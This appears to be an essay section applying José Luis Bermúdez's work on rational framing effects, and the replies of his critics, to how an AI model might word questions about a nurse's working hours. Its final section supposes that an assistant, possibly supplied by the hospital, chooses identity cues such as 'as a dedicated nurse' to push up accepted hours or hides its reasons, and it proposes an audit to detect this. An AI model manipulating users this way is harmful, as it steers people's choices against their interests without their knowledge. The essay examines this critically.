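### Bermúdez's case for conflicting frames

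If Ana chose by relevance or by regret, she would answer from one standpoint. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, in *Frame It Again* (2020), gives her a reason to keep several. He argues that a person can rationally value something differently under two descriptions while knowing that both describe the same thing. Decision theorists, economists and psychologists have mostly regarded this as a mistake.

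One of his examples is Agamemnon, who in Greek tragedy can sail for Troy only if he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and his people, but he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

Ana's case has the same structure, with lower stakes. Suppose that

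$$\text{running a ward} \succ \text{staying in her present job} \succ \text{missing her son's bedtime}$$

where $A \succ B$ means that she prefers $A$ to $B$. The first and last items are two descriptions of the new post. If her preferences ignored descriptions, she would prefer the post to her present job and her present job to the post, which is a contradiction. Bermúdez's solution is to let preferences apply to options as described. Each description brings out genuine reasons, and there may be no third description that does justice to both.

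Unlike an identity frame, which describes the chooser, his frames describe the options. But Agamemnon's two descriptions come from his roles as commander and father, just as Ana's come from her roles as nurse and mother. Ivanković (2022), a reviewer who finds the book's arguments convincing, writes that rationality may sometimes require sensitivity to frames. If Ana thought about the post only as a chance to run a ward, she would overlook some good reasons for refusing it.

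Bermúdez's argument applies only to someone who has both descriptions in mind. If an assistant asks Ana about her career on Monday and she never considers what she would have said as a parent, she is answering from one frame. The argument is therefore a reason to show her both answers. It doesn't determine what number she should choose, but it does mean that the assistant shouldn't treat the gap between 32 and 45 as a mistake for her to correct.

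### What the critics replied

In 2022, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published an article by Bermúdez on rational framing effects, along with 27 commentaries. In *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference* (2022), Mandel found Bermúdez's case original but unconvincing. Mandel points out that the two wordings in a framing experiment sometimes differ in meaning, though researchers usually assume they don't, and that when they do, the results don't show whether people are rational.

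The objection is strong in Ana's case. "Running a ward" and "missing her son's bedtime" describe the same job, but they mention different things about it, so she may just be responding to different information. If so, her preferences aren't an example of a rational framing effect. But considering the job under both descriptions would still be good advice, because she would learn more about it.

Two of the other commentaries discuss incomplete preferences. On this view, Ana may have no overall ranking of the new post and her present job, in which case her different answers don't contradict each other. Each description highlights some of the reasons, and she leans towards whichever job they support. This wouldn't change much for the assistant, since on either view it would be wrong to take her answer to one wording as her complete preference.

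Levy (2022), in *Framing provides reasons*, agrees that responding to frames can be rational but gives a different explanation. He argues that a frame can act as implicit testimony, a hint about what the speaker knows or thinks, which a rational listener takes into account. Flusberg, Thibodeau and Holmes (2022) criticise Bermúdez for concentrating on the individual's reasoning and neglecting the social side of communication. They think many framing effects come from the ordinary, sensible ways people work out what a speaker means.

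This explanation fits an assistant's question better than it fits most priming experiments. The Harvard students had no reason to take questions about their grandparents' languages as advice about money. But if an assistant asks Ana how many hours she would accept "as someone who values health", she may reasonably suspect that it has found something worrying in the rota, and it would then be sensible for her to give a lower number.

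The language model may have mentioned Ana's health only because she said earlier that she was tired, and not as a warning. If so, she reasoned well from a false premise, and thinking more carefully about her own motives wouldn't reveal the mistake. She would have to ask the assistant why it mentioned her health.

In his reply, *Frames and rationality* (2022), Bermúdez welcomes the commentaries that extend his approach and answers those that reject it. Whoever is right, a person can compare frames only if she can think of them, and Ana will mostly consider the ones in the hospital's letter and the assistant's questions.

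### Five ways to ask Ana

An assistant that takes these arguments seriously could word its question in at least five ways.

| Approach | What the assistant might write |
|---|---|
| Name no identity | "How many hours a week would you accept?" |
| Ask Ana which identity matters | "Which parts of your life do you want this decision to fit around? You can name more than one." |
| Ask from several identities and show the differences | "What would suit you if you thought only about your son? Only about your career? Only about your health?" Then: "You said 32, 45 and 38. What explains the gap, and what should I tell the hospital?" |
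| Name one identity and say why | "I'm asking about your health because you told me last month that long shifts gave you migraines. With that in mind, how many hours would you accept?" |
| Use an identity she asked to be held to | "In January you asked me to remind you, whenever work offered you more hours, that you want to be a parent who is home for supper. Should that count here?" |

Nobody appears to have tested these approaches against one another, so the evidence for each is indirect.

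### Naming no identity, or asking Ana to name one

The plain question takes Ana the least effort, and the assistant adds no identity cue by asking it. It is good enough for most of what an assistant asks, such as whether to move a dentist's appointment. But the hospital's letter has probably already made her think as a nurse, and a plain question doesn't change that.

If the wording changes Ana's answer by only an hour or two, the plain question may do little harm, especially if she can revise the draft. But in a lasting contract, one extra hour a week adds up to roughly a full working week over a year.

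Asking Ana which parts of her life matter can bring out something the assistant would not have thought of, for instance that her father has begun to need help in the mornings. It also leaves the choice of identity to her. Klingefjord and colleagues' chatbot interviews suggest that people can answer such a question, but Ana might name her career on the ward and her son at breakfast.

She can also feel bound by her answer. If she says the job must fit around her son, she may feel that working 45 hours would make her a hypocrite, although the evidence that such declarations change later behavior is weak. Inviting her to name several priorities at once would reduce this pressure.

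### Asking from several identities

The words "if you thought only about your son" make it clear that the assistant is asking for only part of Ana's judgment, so it knows not to put 32 in the letter as her final answer.

Bermúdez's argument supports this approach most, because it puts the conflicting frames in front of Ana together. The question about the gap is the most useful part. Ana might explain that she said 32 because of her son's swimming lessons on Thursdays and 45 because she is bored with junior work. The assistant could then ask the hospital for a senior post with Thursdays off, an option it could not have found by averaging 32 and 45.

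The main drawback is time, since Ana has to answer five questions for one letter. Her answers may also influence one another. Benjamin and colleagues varied the order of the tasks in their experiment on race and gender, and reported that the effect of the race questions on patience lasted at least 12 minutes. It was largest at the end, mainly because the control group had become less patient. This is one of their shakier results, but if the effect of a cue can last even a few minutes, Ana will still have her son in mind when she answers the question about her career.

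Asking for an overall number first would give the assistant at least one answer that its later questions hadn't affected. The assistant could also vary the order of its questions each time. A subtler risk is that someone who was content with 40 hours may start to see a conflict because the assistant asked her to answer separately for each identity.

### Naming one identity and giving the reason

If Levy is right that a frame can work as a hint, then stating the reason for the frame turns the hint into a claim that Ana can check. She may reply that her migraines stopped when she changed her glasses. "As someone who values health", with no reason given, leaves her nothing as specific to correct. She also learns from the reason how much the assistant knows. If it is relying only on an old remark of hers, she can stop wondering what it found in the rota.

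The soap and sunscreen experiments suggest that tone matters too. Saying "You told me about your migraines" lets Ana draw her own conclusion, whereas saying "anyone who cared about her health would refuse" tells her what her identity requires.

An honest reason can still push Ana in one direction, because the assistant chose to mention the migraines and not the fortnight when she enjoyed running the ward. Openness may also protect her less than one would hope, as the shopping experiment suggested. The assistant could reduce the problem by adding the best reason on the other side, though that is close to asking from several identities. Naming a single identity makes most sense when the decision falls within one role, or when Ana seems to have forgotten a particular fact.

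### An identity Ana asked to be held to

People sometimes know in advance that they will be tempted. Ana may have noticed that she agrees to extra shifts whenever a manager praises her, and that she later regrets it. If she asks the assistant to remind her that she wants to be home for supper, she has chosen the identity in its question herself, so the assistant doesn't have to guess what she values.

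Of the five approaches, this is the closest to using reflective endorsement, and it has some of the same weaknesses. Ana made the request in a particular mood, perhaps after a bad week, and her son may since have joined a football team that trains at suppertime.

The assistant also has to decide how firmly to hold her to it. If she can cancel the request with one word, it may be useless when the manager is flattering her. If she can't cancel it, the assistant is putting what she wanted in January ahead of what she wants now. She could avoid both problems by asking the assistant to draft whatever she tells it to but wait until the next morning to send it.

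The assistant should store Ana's request in her own words, not as a conclusion such as "puts family first", which could start the memory loop. It should also check what she meant the request to cover, because a promise about supper is a poor guide to whether she should go to a weekend conference.

### Who draws up the list

The result of asking from several identities depends on which ones the assistant includes. Ana's three answers average about 38 hours. If the assistant also asks her "as a daughter" and she says 30, the average falls to about 36. If it instead adds "as the main earner" and "as a mentor to younger nurses", and she says 48 and 46, the average rises to about 42.

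There is no natural way to count identities that would settle the matter. "Parent" could be one identity, or two if Ana distinguishes providing for her children from being at home with them. An assistant can therefore use her answers to find reasons, but should not treat them as votes, because a reason counts the same whether it comes up under one identity or three.

If the hospital supplied the assistant, the assistant's list might include "team player" and leave out "someone who needs sleep". A developer with no stake in Ana's hours could still produce a lopsided list, because language models and their designers tend to list familiar roles. So Ana should name her own considerations before she sees any others. The assistant could then suggest one or two she hasn't mentioned, since a tired nurse's own list would have gaps too.

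### An identity Ana has disowned

Suppose Ana used to pride herself on never refusing a shift, and has told the assistant she is trying to stop being that person. A question that begins "as someone who never lets the ward down" would appeal to an identity she has rejected.

It is unclear whether the question would change Ana's answer. LeBoeuf, Shafir and Bayuk's results suggest it would not, because she no longer identifies with the description. But if the religious sentences affected atheists and agnostics by reminding some of them of a childhood faith, an identity people have disowned may still affect their choices. This seems more likely for an old habit that Ana is still struggling with than for a religion she left years ago.

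The assistant should avoid the phrase because it would either insult Ana without having any effect or move her through a motive she has asked to be free of. This is one of the few points on which Frankfurt's and Watson's accounts would agree, because Ana neither wants the old pride to move her nor thinks it part of a good life.

The assistant can stop using an identity and still use the facts behind it. Ana may dislike the assistant treating her as an invalid, but she still gets migraines. It can mention that the rota includes six nights a month and that nights have set off her migraines before, without calling her someone with a health problem. Deleting the old identity from the assistant's memory may not be enough, because it could infer that identity again from past conversations. It would also need a note not to use that description.

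People also disown identities in anger. If Ana says after a terrible shift that she is finished with nursing, the assistant shouldn't quietly remove her profession from every later question. It could ask her a week later whether she meant it.

### When a well-meant frame becomes manipulation

Benjamin and colleagues noted that a benevolent policymaker could use identity primes to encourage behaviour such as saving, and that policymakers and businesses would also have self-interested reasons to use them. They also suggested that a woman who is the only woman in the queue at a polling station might be more likely to vote for a female candidate. They cite research by Berger, Meredith and Wheeler in which people who voted in a school were more likely to support higher taxes for education, though presumably nobody chose the school for that purpose.

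So an identity cue can influence someone without anyone manipulating her. Every wording probably brings something to mind, but it doesn't follow, as a developer might argue, that an assistant may as well pick the wording that is best for the user. Choosing a wording for the answer it will produce is different from having an influence that nobody can avoid.

If the hospital's own assistant asks Ana how many hours she would accept "as a dedicated nurse" because trials showed that this wording gets the highest numbers, that is clearly manipulation. An assistant with no link to the hospital might think Ana works too hard, and so ask about her son just before it asks about her hours. Its motive is kinder, but it has also chosen the question for the answer it expects and hidden this from her. It could instead tell her that it thinks she works too hard, so that she can disagree.

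A useful check is whether the assistant could tell the person its real reason for mentioning a detail about them without embarrassment. It could say "I mentioned your migraines because they may affect how you cope with nights", but not "I mentioned your son because I want you to give a lower number". A frame may still influence people who know its purpose, so the check works better as a test of the assistant's conduct than as protection for Ana.

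Her failure to complain is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Benjamin and colleagues asked their Michigan participants whether they had been thinking about what the experimenters wanted. Ninety percent said no, they were making the choice they wanted, and none of the others guessed that the study was about race or gender. If the questions did change their choices, the participants didn't notice. But their answers are also consistent with the questions having had no effect on most people.

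Intent is harder to establish in software than in a person. A company that trains its assistant to get more offers accepted may end up with one that mentions careers to nurses, even though nobody at the company decided it should. An outside auditor could look for the pattern without establishing intent, by giving the same letter and the same fictional nurse to the hospital's assistant and to an independent one, a thousand times each, and counting how often each mentioned her profession. If the hospital's assistant did so 70% of the time and the independent one 40%, the hospital should explain the difference to its nurses, even if nobody planned it.
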